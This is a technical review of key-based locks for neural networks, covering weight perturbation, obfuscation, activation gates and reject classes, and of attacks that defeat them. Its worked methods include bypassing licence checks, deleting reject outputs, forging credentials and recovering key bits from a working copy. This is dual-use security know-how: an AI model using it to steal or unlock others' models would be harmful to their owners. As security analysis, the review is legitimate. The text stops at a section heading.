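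In 2019 Cai, Chen and colleagues, in *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption*, used gradients to lock image classifiers. Their method adds up the gradients over a set of labelled images and selects the N weights in each layer with the largest |g|. It then moves each of these weights by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. For a small ε, the loss rises by roughly

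ε × (|g1| + |g2| + … + |gN|)

Training uses the same gradient to reduce the loss, so the lock is in effect a training step in reverse, applied to very few weights. The key lists the positions of those weights and the direction of each change.

*AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) alters one weight at a time. It uses 300 labelled images to find the most sensitive weight in a layer and moves that weight by up to 7% of the layer's range. It then recalculates the gradient before choosing again, because each change affects how sensitive the other weights are. It stops when the loss passes a threshold. In the table, the ImageNet results are from Cai and colleagues, and the results on the other datasets are from Xue and colleagues. GTSRB contains photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

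| Network | Images | Weights altered | Accuracy before | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | up to 20 per layer | 69.75% | 0.70% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | up to 30 per layer | 76.13% | 0.44% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | up to 20 per layer | 77.38% | 0.14% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | up to 30 per layer | 71.59% | 0.82% |
| DenseNet | Fashion-MNIST | 23 in total | 91.01% | 10.36% |
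| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 47 in total | 92.02% | 10.86% |
| AlexNet | GTSRB | 48 in total | 94.85% | 6.94% |

Altering roughly 2,000 of ResNet-101's about 44 million weights reduced its accuracy almost to the level of guessing. Deeper ResNets lost accuracy faster as the number of altered weights grew, which Cai and colleagues attribute to errors that build up from layer to layer.

*CoreLocker* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) chooses which weights to remove without using labelled images. It ranks filters, the small groups of weights that detect patterns in an image, by the sum of their weights' absolute values. It then sets the highest-ranked filters to zero and keeps the removed values as the key. The network depends heavily on large weights because they amplify the signals passing through them. Removing 5% reduced every tested model to chance accuracy, which is 1% on CIFAR-100. An owner can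 also remove less and give away a weakened version that customers pay to restore.

Wang and colleagues found that larger networks were more fragile. They trained 80 plain networks on MNIST to an average accuracy of 98.6%, then removed 0.002% of the weights from each. Accuracy fell to 10% in most of the networks with more than nine hidden layers and more than 5,000 neurons per layer.

### A ruined output is not a hidden model

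Cai and colleagues conclude that their method leaves networks "strictly protected", and Xue and colleagues call the altered weights "undetectable for malicious attackers". Both methods depend on hiding which weights were changed, so they limit each change to keep the new value within the layer's normal range. With ε = 0.1 the altered weights of ResNet-18 were inconspicuous, but with ε = 0.5 many stood out as the largest in their layer.

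Unlike a cipher, the gradient methods need to hide which weights were altered, because they leave more than 99.9% of the weights readable and correct. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that someone who learned the positions of the altered weights could crack the lock easily. That person would only have to guess whether each value had gone up or down.

Cai and colleagues tested whether a locked network could still be used to attack the original. They used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network misclassify them. The calculation normally requires the network's weights. Examples calculated from the original ResNet-18 cut its accuracy from 69.75% to 10.47%. Examples calculated from the locked file, which could classify almost nothing correctly, still cut the original's accuracy to 46.34%. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to characteristics of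 the network that survive the lock, but they also point out that adversarial examples often work on networks other than the one used to make them. The experiment did not include an unrelated network for comparison, so it cannot show how much each effect contributed.

Xue and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the encryption method but not the key. The attacker recalculates the gradient on the encrypted model, selects the weights the method would have chosen and reverses the change. This raised accuracy from 10.36% to 56.28% on Fashion-MNIST, from 10.86% to 62.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.94% to 63.92% on GTSRB. Xue and colleagues consider the method robust to this attack because accuracy stays well below the original level. But the attacker recovered this much accuracy without further training, and fine-tuning is a separate way to repair the model.

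*CoreLocker* is less open to this attack because the removed values are not in the file, so reversing a small step will not restore them. Wang and colleagues also claim "provable guarantees", but their theorems only compare the locked network with the original and do not cover an attacker who tries to repair it. The theorem meant to show that the two networks' outputs differ widely also gives only a maximum for the probability of a large difference, whereas a guarantee would require a minimum.

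The paper also cites an estimate that a supercomputer would need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network. But an attacker only needs to find values for the missing weights that make the network accurate, even if they differ from the originals.

### Keeping the lock through updates

Companies often fine-tune a model after shipping it, for example to suit a new customer. This training tends to repair the damage done by locks that change a few weights. Much of the *CoreLocker* team addressed this problem in November 2025 with AdaLoc, the scheme that lists the position and original value of each key weight.

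AdaLoc ranks filters or neurons by the sum of their absolute weights and takes the top 5% as the key. Later updates change only the key weights, so the owner can send customers a new key instead of a new model. Anyone without the key still has the other 95%, with zeros in place of the key weights. For a network with 60 million weights, the key would contain about 3 million values, compared with a few dozen in *AdvParams*.

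Wang and colleagues tested three image networks and three language networks on six tasks. The models matched or exceeded the accuracy of full fine-tuning when run with the key. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 1.02% without the key, whereas models protected by earlier locks reached up to 87.01% after the same kind of update.

The 87% is also evidence that retraining could remove the earlier locks. An owner who adapted a locked model to new data removed the lock unintentionally, and an attacker with similar data could do the same on purpose. AdaLoc prevents accidental removal by restricting which weights the owner trains, but an attacker can still train all of them.

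The paper claims to offer "provable assurances for secure and adaptable AI model usage". Its argument for the lock begins with the variance of the network's output, or how much the output varies across inputs. Removing a fraction α of the weights in each of L layers, largest first, multiplies the main term in an upper bound on this variance by at most (1 − α)^L. With α = 0.05, (1 − α)^L is 0.60 for 10 layers and 0.006 for 100.

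But low variance does not imply low accuracy. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 reduces their variance a millionfold but changes none of its answers, because the highest score is still the highest. The evidence that AdaLoc makes a model useless without the key therefore comes from the experiments.

### KeyObf and the bypassed check

An attacker can also bypass a lock. Much commercial software checks a product key and then runs normally, so an attacker who finds the check can edit the program to skip it. *Deep-Lock* made this point in 2020 and argued that a network should instead need the key to compute its answer. An experiment published in November 2026 compared the two designs.

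Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service*, call their scheme KeyObf. It multiplies the weights and biases of a chosen layer by a secret number α between 0.1 and 0.4, which shrinks that layer's output by the same factor. At a later point, called a coupling layer, the network has to multiply by 1/α to restore the correct values. KeyObf splits this correction into two factors:

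1/α = embedded factor × key factor

The model contains only the embedded factor. If α is 0.2, the correction is 5, which could be the product of an embedded factor of 0.25 and a key factor of 20. Without the key factor, the values leaving the coupling layer are 20 times too small. Because the key factor multiplies activations at every inference, KeyObf works somewhat like an activation gate in addition to scrambling weights.

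The owner derives the key factors from a master key and encrypts them separately for each customer with AES-256-GCM. This produces a credential, a small file that only that customer's key can open. All customers receive the same model, so adding a customer requires only a new credential. KeyObf also disguises the model by renaming its operations, adding dummy connections and moving the weights from the model file into compiled code.

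The tests covered six image classifiers on CIFAR-100. With a valid key and credential, average accuracy was 71.38%, compared with 71.39% for the original models. In normal use, the software does not run with a wrong key, so wrong-key accuracy can't be reported.

Song and colleagues then bypassed this refusal under controlled conditions. They compared the full scheme with a version that had the same disguises and credential check but no key binding, so the model itself contained the whole correction 1/α. They also included two earlier tools for disguising models, ModelObfuscator and DynaMO, which have no check to bypass.

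| Version | Without a credential | With the check bypassed | Weights extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | runs normally | no check | 100% |
| ModelObfuscator | runs normally | no check | 97.76% |
| DynaMO | runs normally | no check | 51.60% |
| KeyObf without key binding | refuses to run | runs normally | 48.90% |
| Full KeyObf | refuses to run | gives invalid output | 48.90% |

The versions of KeyObf with and without key binding look equally secure until someone bypasses the check. The version without key binding then runs normally, because its check only decides whether to start a complete program. The full version also starts, but it lacks numbers that the calculation needs. Key binding added only about 0.3% to the average running time.

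As the last column shows, a tool that inspects the running program extracted 48.9% of the weights from both versions, so binding the key to the calculation did not hide the weights any better. Song and colleagues claim only "a certain degree of model protection" against the attacks they tried.

The attacker in the bypass test also could not search for the missing factors, which, unlike a cipher key, need not be exact. In one arrangement of ResNet56, all the key factors could be about 20% too high or too low and the model still kept at least 90% of its original accuracy. In a stricter arrangement, the tolerance was between 3% and 5%.

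Song and colleagues therefore ran a separate search on the stricter arrangement. The attacker had 100 labelled images, knew that each factor lay between 10 and 50, and could measure the model's loss for 2,000 sets of guesses. With one factor for each of the 10 coupling layers, the search succeeded in all three trials and reached an average accuracy of 68.2%. With a separate factor for each of the 352 channels, it failed every time and ended at 1.9% accuracy.

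The finer division may add less protection than this result suggests. All the channels at one coupling layer share the same α, so each channel's two factors multiply to the same number. Where KeyObf inserts a separate coupling layer, an attacker who can edit it could delete the embedded factors and multiply every channel by a single guess at 1/α. This would reduce the 352 unknown numbers to 10, each between 2.5 and 10, and the search succeeded easily with 10. Song and colleagues did not test this attack. The attacker would first have to find the coupling layers in the compiled code, so success would depend largely on how well the renamed operations and dummy connections hide them.

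## Accuracy tests of activation gates

A wrong key makes a scrambled network less accurate because it leaves the wrong weights in memory. A gated network has the same weights whatever key the user supplies, so a wrong key lowers its accuracy only if the network relies on the right one. Training largely determines whether it does. Designers of gates therefore measure accuracy with the right key, a wrong key and no key, and the three results are not always in the expected order.

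### Sign flips at chosen neurons

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, designed HPNN, the scheme behind the sign flips in the two-neuron network. For a locked neuron with weights A, inputs x and bias b, the gate computes

z = (−1)^K (Ax + b)

before the activation function, so a key bit K of 1 reverses the sign of the sum. The owner picks the key before training and holds it fixed while the weights adjust around it.

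In a fully connected layer, where every neuron has its own weights, key-controlled sign flips should not reduce accuracy. A neuron with K = 1 that starts training from weights A trains exactly like an ordinary neuron that starts from −A, and random starting values are negative as often as positive. The trained network is therefore an ordinary one with the signs of some neurons' weights reversed. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, describes HPNN's weights and key bits as closely entangled, but here the link is only one sign per neuron, which the owner could also have reversed after training. Convolutional layers can differ because they apply the same few weights at every position in an image. If a key bit controls a single position, no change to the weights can reproduce the flip, and the network has to adapt to it during training.

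The owner of an HPNN model publishes the locked file on a model-sharing site and puts the key in a chip. The assumed attacker has the file and possibly some of the training data. Chakraborty and colleagues claim that only someone with the trusted device can run the model as intended, and they report that unauthorised use lowered accuracy by 73.22 to 80.17 percentage points, depending on the network and dataset. A loss of 80 points would leave a ten-class network that starts at 90% no more accurate than random guessing. They also report that the lock withstood fine-tuning. *RBNN* (2021), which locks networks by rearranging their parameters, objects that HPNN needs secure key storage, which cheaper phones are unlikely to have.

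HPNN locks what Li and colleagues call "a small subset" of the hidden neurons. In their own versions they locked between 32 and 196, with one key bit for each, and trained every network with its key until it stopped improving. They then averaged the accuracy over 16 random wrong keys:

| Network and images | Right key | Wrong key, 32 bits | 64 bits | 128 bits | 196 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
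| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 98.1% | 27.6% | 10.4% | 7.5% | – |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.0% | 86.7% | 49.9% | 16.4% | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | – | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | – | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

A wrong 128-bit key ruins the smallest network's accuracy but barely affects the two large ones. The smallest network has only 320 hidden neurons, 256 in the first layer and 64 in the second, so splitting the 128 bits equally between the layers locks every neuron in the second. The usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 computes about 557,000 hidden values for each image. If each bit controls one of them, 196 bits control about one value in 2,800, and only half of the bits in a random wrong key are incorrect.

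HPNN's much larger accuracy drops must therefore come from smaller networks, more locked neurons or a more damaging choice of neurons. An attacker with the ResNet-18 in the table would hardly need the key, although Li and colleagues recovered the whole key from a working copy.

Other designers choose their neurons more carefully. *LLA* picks neurons linked to the few unusually large values that language models depend on, then shuffles values in a single block of the model. *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (2023) reports that locking five of the 50,782 neurons in VGG-19 is enough. Locking only one or two left models vulnerable to reverse engineering, so the paper recommends locking 10%, or about 5,000 neurons in VGG-19. However, locking 50 neurons instead of 10 in a ResNet-18 had already lowered accuracy by 13.8%.

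### Keys from a secret family

HPNN has one right key, whereas the gate in *SpanKey* accepts any combination of its m secret vectors. Yan stores these vectors as the rows of a table B. For each run, software picks m random coefficients α and adds up the vectors in those proportions:

k = αᵀB

Suppose B has two rows, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The coefficients 2 and −1 give the key (2, −1, 2, −1). Every valid key has equal first and third entries and equal second and fourth entries, so (2, −1, 0, 3) is not valid. The wrong keys in Yan's tests are random vectors, which are almost always far from any valid key.

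The additive gate computes h + γk, where γ is the gate's strength. The multiplicative gate scales each value separately:

h′ = h × (1 + γ tanh(k))

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With γ = 0.5, the key above and h = (1, 3, 0, 2), the additive gate gives (2, 2.5, 1, 1.5) and the multiplicative gate gives about (1.48, 1.86, 0, 1.24). The multiplicative gate leaves zeros at zero and cannot change any value by more than 50%. Yan usually places one gate near the input and another about halfway through the network.

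Running without a key means k = 0, which leaves h unchanged in both versions. It also means α = 0, so "no key" formally belongs to the family of valid keys. A gated MNIST network in Yan's paper rejected 81.7% of images when it received no key, so Yan's statement that any choice of α gives an equally valid key cannot be quite right.

### How a network learns to ignore its key

Yan first trained networks only on runs with the right key, in the hope that wrong keys would do damage by themselves. Often they did not:

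| Images | Gate | No key | Right key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | additive | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | multiplicative | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | additive | 85.1% | 85.8% | 57.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | multiplicative | 58.3% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | additive | 84.4% | 84.4% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | multiplicative | 81.8% | 90.4% | 90.1% |

With the multiplicative gate on CIFAR-10, a wrong key lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was far higher with a wrong key than with no key. With the additive gate on CIFAR-10, accuracy was the same without a key as with the right one, although the gate otherwise looked like the strongest in the table. Anyone who had the file could therefore bypass this gate by omitting the key.

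Yan calls the cause key absorption. During training, the key changes at every run and carries no information about the image. It therefore acts as noise, and the network does best if its later layers become insensitive to it. In Yan's margin-flip formula, Φ(−M/s), s is the typical change in the right class's lead. For an additive gate, s equals γσ, where σ measures how strongly a change in the gated values moves that lead. The owner fixes γ, but training can shrink σ. If it does, the wrong key still disturbs the activations as much as before but no longer affects the answer.

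A network could in principle learn to ignore only the few directions in which valid keys lie and stay sensitive to all others. The additive CIFAR-10 result fits this description, since the network tolerates valid keys, including the zero key, but loses accuracy with wrong ones. But nothing in the training penalises a network for ignoring every direction, and the multiplicative gate makes it easier to do so. According to Yan, the network can weaken a multiplying key by adjusting the size of the activations that the key multiplies, whereas the size of an added key doesn't depend on the activations.

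### Training on unauthorised runs

The remedy is to show the network wrong keys during training and to penalise it for answering well. Yan adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss with the right key + λ × deny loss

The deny loss applies to runs with a wrong key, and λ sets its weight (0.1 here). Yan compared several deny losses with the multiplicative gate on CIFAR-10. One rewards flat outputs, in which all ten classes are equally likely. Another, the margin version, requires the correct class to score at least 1 point higher with the right key than with a wrong one. The reject-class version adds an eleventh output meaning "unauthorised" and trains the network to choose it whenever the key is wrong.

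| Deny loss | No key | Right key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| Flat output | 47.8% | 79.2% | 64.4% |
| Margin | 77.1% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| Reject class | 0.0% | 90.3% | 0.0% |

The flat-output loss lowered right-key accuracy by more than 10 points, because the same layers had to produce confident predictions with the right key and flat outputs with the wrong one. The margin loss did not help, because training can reduce it by raising the right class's score with the right key instead of lowering that score with the wrong key, and even a lowered score may still be the highest of the ten.

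In shorter runs, Yan closed that gap by also penalising high scores for the other classes under a wrong key. Wrong-key accuracy fell to 50.9%, while right-key accuracy fell by about two points. No other deny loss reached a lower wrong-key accuracy on CIFAR-10 without a reject class, but 50.9% is still five times the accuracy of random guessing.

The reject class appears to solve the problem completely. To test whether it needs the secret family, Yan replaced the structured keys with random vectors and changed nothing else. Accuracy was 89.5% with "right" keys and 89.4% with "wrong" ones, and the network never chose the reject class. Yan concludes that the family structure is necessary.

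The control shows only that right keys need some recognisable feature. Right and wrong keys were drawn afresh each time from the same distribution, so no network could learn to tell them apart. A single fixed secret vector, or a short list of them, might work equally well, but the comparison included neither.

The reject class worked in other networks too. In a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the network rejected every wrong-key input and reached 75.5% with the right key. Yan estimates, but did not measure, that the same network without a gate would reach 80% to 84% after equally short training, which would mean the gate lowers accuracy by roughly 5 to 8 points. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, GPT-2 reached 90.1% and the newer Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 94.5%, and both scored 0% with wrong keys. Qwen's training was unstable until Yan reduced the gate's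 strength and the weight of the deny loss.

### What a score of zero measures

A network that has lost all ability to classify CIFAR-10 images should still score about 10% by chance, so that loss alone doesn't explain a score of 0%. This is even clearer on SST-2, which has only two possible answers, because anyone could get perfect accuracy from a classifier that was always wrong by reversing its answers.

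The zeros arise because the reject class gets the highest score. Yan defines accuracy for these networks in two ways. In describing the test procedure, Yan compares the label with the highest-scoring real class, ignoring the reject class. In the section on deny losses, Yan uses the highest-scoring class overall and counts a rejection as an error. Suppose a wrong key produces scores of 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 9 for "reject" on a photograph of a cat. The answer is right by the first definition and wrong by the second. Only the second definition can plausibly produce the reported zeros.

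An attacker who has the file can delete the reject output and read the other ten. The main results do not report how accurate those ten outputs are under a wrong key, which is the figure that matters for such an attacker. Three other findings suggest that the network keeps much of its knowledge under a wrong key.

One test ran a gated MNIST network without a key. The network rejected 81.7% of the digits and classified 18.3% correctly. These figures add up to 100%, so, to within rounding, the network correctly classified every digit it did not reject.

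Yan also tested a variant that gave the refusal a separate output and left the ten class scores alone. On unauthorised runs, this output signalled refusal with a probability of about 0.98, compared with 0.006 with the right key. But a wrong key barely reduced the accuracy of the class scores, which were right 86.2% of the time, compared with 88.2% with the right key.

The remaining reason is that the deny loss does not by itself put a rival ahead of the leading real class. On a wrong-key run, it raises the reject score and lowers each real class's score in proportion to the probability the network gives that class. The leading class falls fastest, so its lead shrinks, but two classes with equal scores fall at the same rate. Yan likewise attributes the method's success to not having to reorder the real classes. Keeping their order helps right-key accuracy, but it could also help an attacker.

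The same calculation shows how quickly rejection develops. Each training step raises the reject score in proportion to the probability still assigned to the real classes. The increases therefore shrink as rejection succeeds, and the reject score's lead grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Yan's third proposition gives this logarithmic rate, but the derivation in the paper's appendix gives linear growth because one step mistakenly applies a bound on the real classes' probability to the reject class. The error makes little practical difference, since 20 passes through the MNIST training data were enough for almost complete rejection.

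A network with a reject class therefore resembles ordinary software with a licence check. The check is spread over many weights and is harder to find than a line of code, but its result appears at one labelled output. Yan does not claim that the gate is cryptographically secure, and acknowledges that anyone who has the model file and a few labelled examples can remove it.

### Gates in text generators

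A text generator gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It has no list of classes to which a designer could add a refusal. The usual measure of its quality is perplexity (lower is better), the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that spreads its probability evenly over N tokens has a perplexity of N, so GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, would have a perplexity of 50,257 if it gave every token the same probability.

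Yan trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles with the multiplicative gate, using a deny loss that rewards flat outputs on runs without a key. The strength γ made a large difference:

| γ | No key | Right key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.87 | 13.87 | 13.87 |
| 0.5 | 40,864 | 13.99 | 39,579 |
| 1.0 | 42,263 | 14.77 | 38,358 |
| 2.0 | 42,248 | 17.39 | 20,194 |

At γ = 0.01, the key changes each value by at most 1%, and the network performed similarly with the right key, a wrong key or no key. At 0.5, perplexity was close to that of guessing without the right key and almost unchanged for authorised users. The deny loss covered only missing keys, so the damage from wrong keys is a side effect of that training. Above γ = 1, the gate can reverse the sign of a value as well as scale it. At 2.0, it made the model worse for authorised users and better for people with a wrong key.

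These results are more convincing than the zeros, because there is no separate reject output to delete. But perplexity can be high even when the right token ranks first. If the model gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities, with the right one slightly ahead, perplexity is close to 50,000, yet a program that always picks the top token writes normal text. Dividing all the scores by a large number would flatten the probabilities this way without changing the top choice, as it would in a classifier. Measuring how often the right token ranks first would show whether this is happening.

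Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, puts a gate between a language model's last hidden state and the layer that turns it into token scores. The gate multiplies the hidden state, a vector H, by an orthonormal matrix T, which can swap entries, flip their signs and reflect the whole vector, but never changes its length. The inverse, T⁻¹, undoes the transform exactly, so no information is lost. The server derives a new T for each request from a secret and a fresh random number.

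Khan's published formula does not restore the hidden state when the key is right, although Khan says it does. For an authorised request it computes HT⁻¹, where H is the hidden state, but no earlier step has multiplied H by T, so the inverse has nothing to cancel. Suppose H is (3, 1), T swaps the two entries, and the model scores one token at twice the first entry and another at twice the second. The ordinary model scores them 6 and 2. T⁻¹ also swaps the entries, so the gate changes the state to (1, 3) and the scores to 2 and 6.

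In Khan's own test, the authorised output for each of six prompts was identical under five different random numbers. If the software applied only the inverse, each random number would have scrambled the output differently. The test therefore indicates that the gate either applies T and T⁻¹ one after the other or leaves authorised requests alone. Neither has any net effect, so the stored model produces normal hidden states and has a normal output layer. Someone who runs it without the gate gets unscrambled output.

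The lock also depends on the training examples. Khan gave each of three roles (general, code and mathematics) a key phrase to put before the prompt, then trained the model to do the task when the phrase was present and to reply with a fixed block message when it was absent. Khan tested each key on each kind of prompt and recorded how often the output was substantial and suited to the role. For Llama 3.2, the matching key succeeded on 93% to 96% of prompts and a key for another role on 3% to 8%. For Qwen2.5, matching keys succeeded on at least 91% of prompts and other keys on at most 10%.

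The tests of output quality used only 20 examples per task. On school mathematics problems, Llama's score fell from 0.944 (17 of 18 correct) before the lock was added to 0.667 (12 of 18) with the lock and the right key. Khan attributes the drop to the small sample, which is possible, but the sample is also too small to show that the lock is harmless.

Without a key, Llama's perplexity rose to 1.25 million, which Khan takes as a sign that the scrambled state makes the scores incoherent. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. A perplexity ten times higher means that the model confidently predicted other tokens. Khan had trained it to predict the block message when no key is given, so it was probably predicting that message. If so, the block message has the same role as the reject class in a classifier.

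In production, if a request has no valid key, the server returns the block message without running the model. This is effective against an attacker who can only query the model, which is the kind Khan has in mind, but it is a login check and would work equally well in front of an ordinary model. Khan describes the scheme as "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content" and assumes that nobody can remove the gate from the serving software. Khan also does not claim that the scheme resists distillation by people who have valid keys.

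### A disturbance that is on by default

Designers can also leave the trained weights unchanged and add the damage afterwards. *LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) inserts a fixed disturbance Δ into some channels of an image classifier, where a channel is the set of values that one filter produces across an image. The software cancels the disturbance only when the input contains a credential.

The method chooses the channels by gradient, much as the sparse weight locks choose their weights. It ranks channels by how strongly the loss reacts to their weights, takes the top share, and then adjusts Δ in small steps that increase the error as much as possible within a fixed size limit. This takes 50 to 100 sample images and no retraining. For CIFAR-10, with 1,000 authorised and 1,000 unauthorised images, Pei and colleagues report:

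| Network | Authorised | 20% of channels disturbed | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 88.6% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 79.2% | 25.6% | 9.0% |
| ViT-Tiny | 91.8% | 27.8% | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| ViT-Small | 89.4% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| DenseNet | 95.8% | 11.3% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| AlexNet | 90.5% | 11.0% | 9.8% | 9.0% |

There is no reject class here, so accuracy near 10% means that the answers are no better than guessing. Random noise of the same maximum size in the same channels reduced accuracy much less. With 60% of ResNet-18's channels disturbed, accuracy was 85.4% with random noise and 13.6% with the calculated disturbance. This fits the results for HPNN and *SpanKey*, in which residual networks such as ResNet-18 often lost little accuracy with random wrong keys. A designer who wants unauthorised users to get bad answers has to aim the disturbance at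 the network's weak points or train the network to react to it.

The owner can calculate the disturbance without the original training images. Pei and colleagues calculated one from CIFAR-10 and applied it to 60% of the channels in networks trained on other datasets. The gap between authorised and unauthorised accuracy was 70.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 46.1 on STL-10, whose images are larger and less similar to those in CIFAR-10.

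The credential is a 32-bit string hidden in the image. The software looks at 32 chosen values in the output of the first layer and reads one binary digit from each, the sixth after the binary point. For a value y, this digit is

b = ⌊|y| × 2⁶⌋ mod 2

If y is 0.40, multiplying it by 64 gives 25.6, which rounds down to 25. This is odd, so the bit is 1. Increasing y to 0.41 gives 26.24, which rounds down to 26, so the bit becomes 0. Pixel changes too small for a person to see are therefore enough to write the string into an image. Only 15.6% of credentials still worked after moderate JPEG compression (quality 80), though repeated rounds of embedding raised this to 99.8%.

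If the bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, an ordinary image has a 2⁻³² probability, or about one in 4.3 billion, of passing the check by accident. Pei and colleagues use this figure to show that ordinary inputs will not unlock the model by coincidence. It is sound for that purpose, but it does not measure how hard it is for an attacker to unlock the model deliberately.

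Even blind guessing is feasible on a device without a query limit, which is the setting the scheme was designed for. The protected ResNet-18 processed 5,875 images a second on a laptop. At that rate, 4.3 billion random images take about eight and a half days.

An attacker who knows the string and where to write it can produce a credential almost at once, because the search deals with a few bits at a time. Pei and colleagues generated 1,000 in under two seconds. Security therefore depends on keeping the string and the positions secret, but an attacker with authorised images and the first layer's weights can work out both. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, that layer produces 65,536 values per image. Across 20 authorised images, each of the 32 chosen values gives the same bit every time, whereas an unrelated value does so with a probability of only about one in 524,000. The attacker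 can expect to find all 32 positions with few if any false matches, and can then read the string from them. Pei and colleagues' forgery tests gave the attacker 500 pairs of images but did not include this calculation.

It requires the model file, which the attacker assumed by Pei and colleagues does not have. That attacker knows the architecture and the general method but can only send queries and read the answers, while signed firmware protects the model's memory and code. Under those conditions, an outsider cannot inspect the first layer or switch off the disturbance. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can modify the model could find the protection and bypass it. The file contains the original weights, unaltered, so an attacker who removes the disturbance does not need to repair them.

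## Attacks that recover the key from a working copy

Someone who buys a device containing a locked model often has the model's file too, because owners who use schemes such as HPNN publish it. The buyer can run the file under any key, compare its answers with the device's, and discard every key that gives different answers. In 2024, Li and colleagues used this comparison in an attack that recovered the whole key of every HPNN-locked network they tried.

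### The precedent of locked circuits

HPNN adapts logic locking, a technique that chip designers use against dishonest factories. The designer adds gates that each depend on a key bit and sends the factory the locked design without the key. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a wrong key bit inverts the signal on one wire.

In 2015 Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik published an attack that needs the locked design and one unlocked chip. The attacker sets up two copies of the design that share an input but have separate keys. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then searches for an input that makes the copies give different outputs. The attacker feeds this input to the unlocked chip and adds the condition that a key must reproduce the chip's output. The attacker repeats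 this until the solver can find no more such inputs. At that point, all the keys that meet all the conditions work equally well.

The attack is fast because one answer can eliminate many keys. In the two-neuron network, with a copy that returns only the class, the answer to (2, 1) eliminates two of the four keys, and the answer to (4, 3) leaves only the key 10. If every query halved the number of remaining keys, finding a 128-bit key would take 128 queries. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the attack's running time and number of queries as well as the key's length.

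Circuit designers responded with locks such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, in which each wrong key spoils the output for a single input pattern. Each query then eliminates very few keys, but a chip with a wrong key also works almost perfectly. According to *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026), attackers broke solver-resistant locks by analysing the structure of the locked design. SCONE, a recent scheme, adds encoded inputs to enlarge the search. *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (2026) found that these inputs depend entirely on the original ones, and recovered the relation between them from the locked design in every benchmark.

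The solver attack does not transfer directly to neural networks, because they compute with real numbers rather than the zeros and ones of a circuit. Li and colleagues also consider it computationally infeasible to solve for a large network's whole key at once, so they looked for a way to test the key's bits separately.

### Finding one key bit

A ReLU neuron has a switching point where its sum is zero, with output that stays at zero on one side and rises on the other. Reversing the sign of the sum swaps the two sides but doesn't move the switching point, because a sum of zero stays zero. Someone who has the file can therefore find the point without knowing the neuron's key bit, and needs the working copy only to learn which side is flat.

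The attacker can find a switching point without any queries by picking a line through the input space and calculating the neuron's stored sum at points along it. When the sum changes sign between two points, the attacker keeps halving the gap until the sum is practically zero. In the small network, neuron 1's stored sum is −x1 + x2, and one of its switching points is (2, 2).

The attacker then needs a direction v that changes this neuron's sum and no other sum in the layer. If A is the table of the layer's stored weights, and e is a list with 1 for the chosen neuron and 0 for the rest, v has to satisfy

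A v = e

Here this means −v1 + v2 = 1 and v1 + v2 = 0, so v is (−0.5, 0.5). A small step each way along v gives two new inputs, and the attacker sends all three to the authorised copy:

| Input | Stored sum of neuron 1 | Output of the authorised copy |
|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 2.1) | 0.2 | −2 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | −2 |
| (2.1, 1.9) | −0.2 | −1.4 |

If the key bit were 0, the neuron would switch on where the stored sum is positive, and the output would change at (1.9, 2.1). It changes at (2.1, 1.9) instead. The chip must be reversing the sign, so the key bit is 1.

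Neuron 2 switches at (2, 0), where the copy returns 6. The copy returns 5.8 at (2.1, 0.1), where the stored sum is positive, and 6 at (1.9, −0.1), so this neuron's bit is 0. The attacker has found the key 10 with six queries. This is no better than trying all four keys, but each further bit adds only three queries and doubles the number of keys.

Cryptanalysts use much the same test to steal a network without its file. A method described in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) finds a neuron's sign by checking whether the output at a chosen input equals the output at either of two other inputs. An attacker with a gated file already has the weights, but an attacker without the file has to work them out as well. Li and colleagues note that a leading attack of this type needed more than two million queries to reconstruct part of a network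 with fewer than 1,000 neurons.

### Working through the layers

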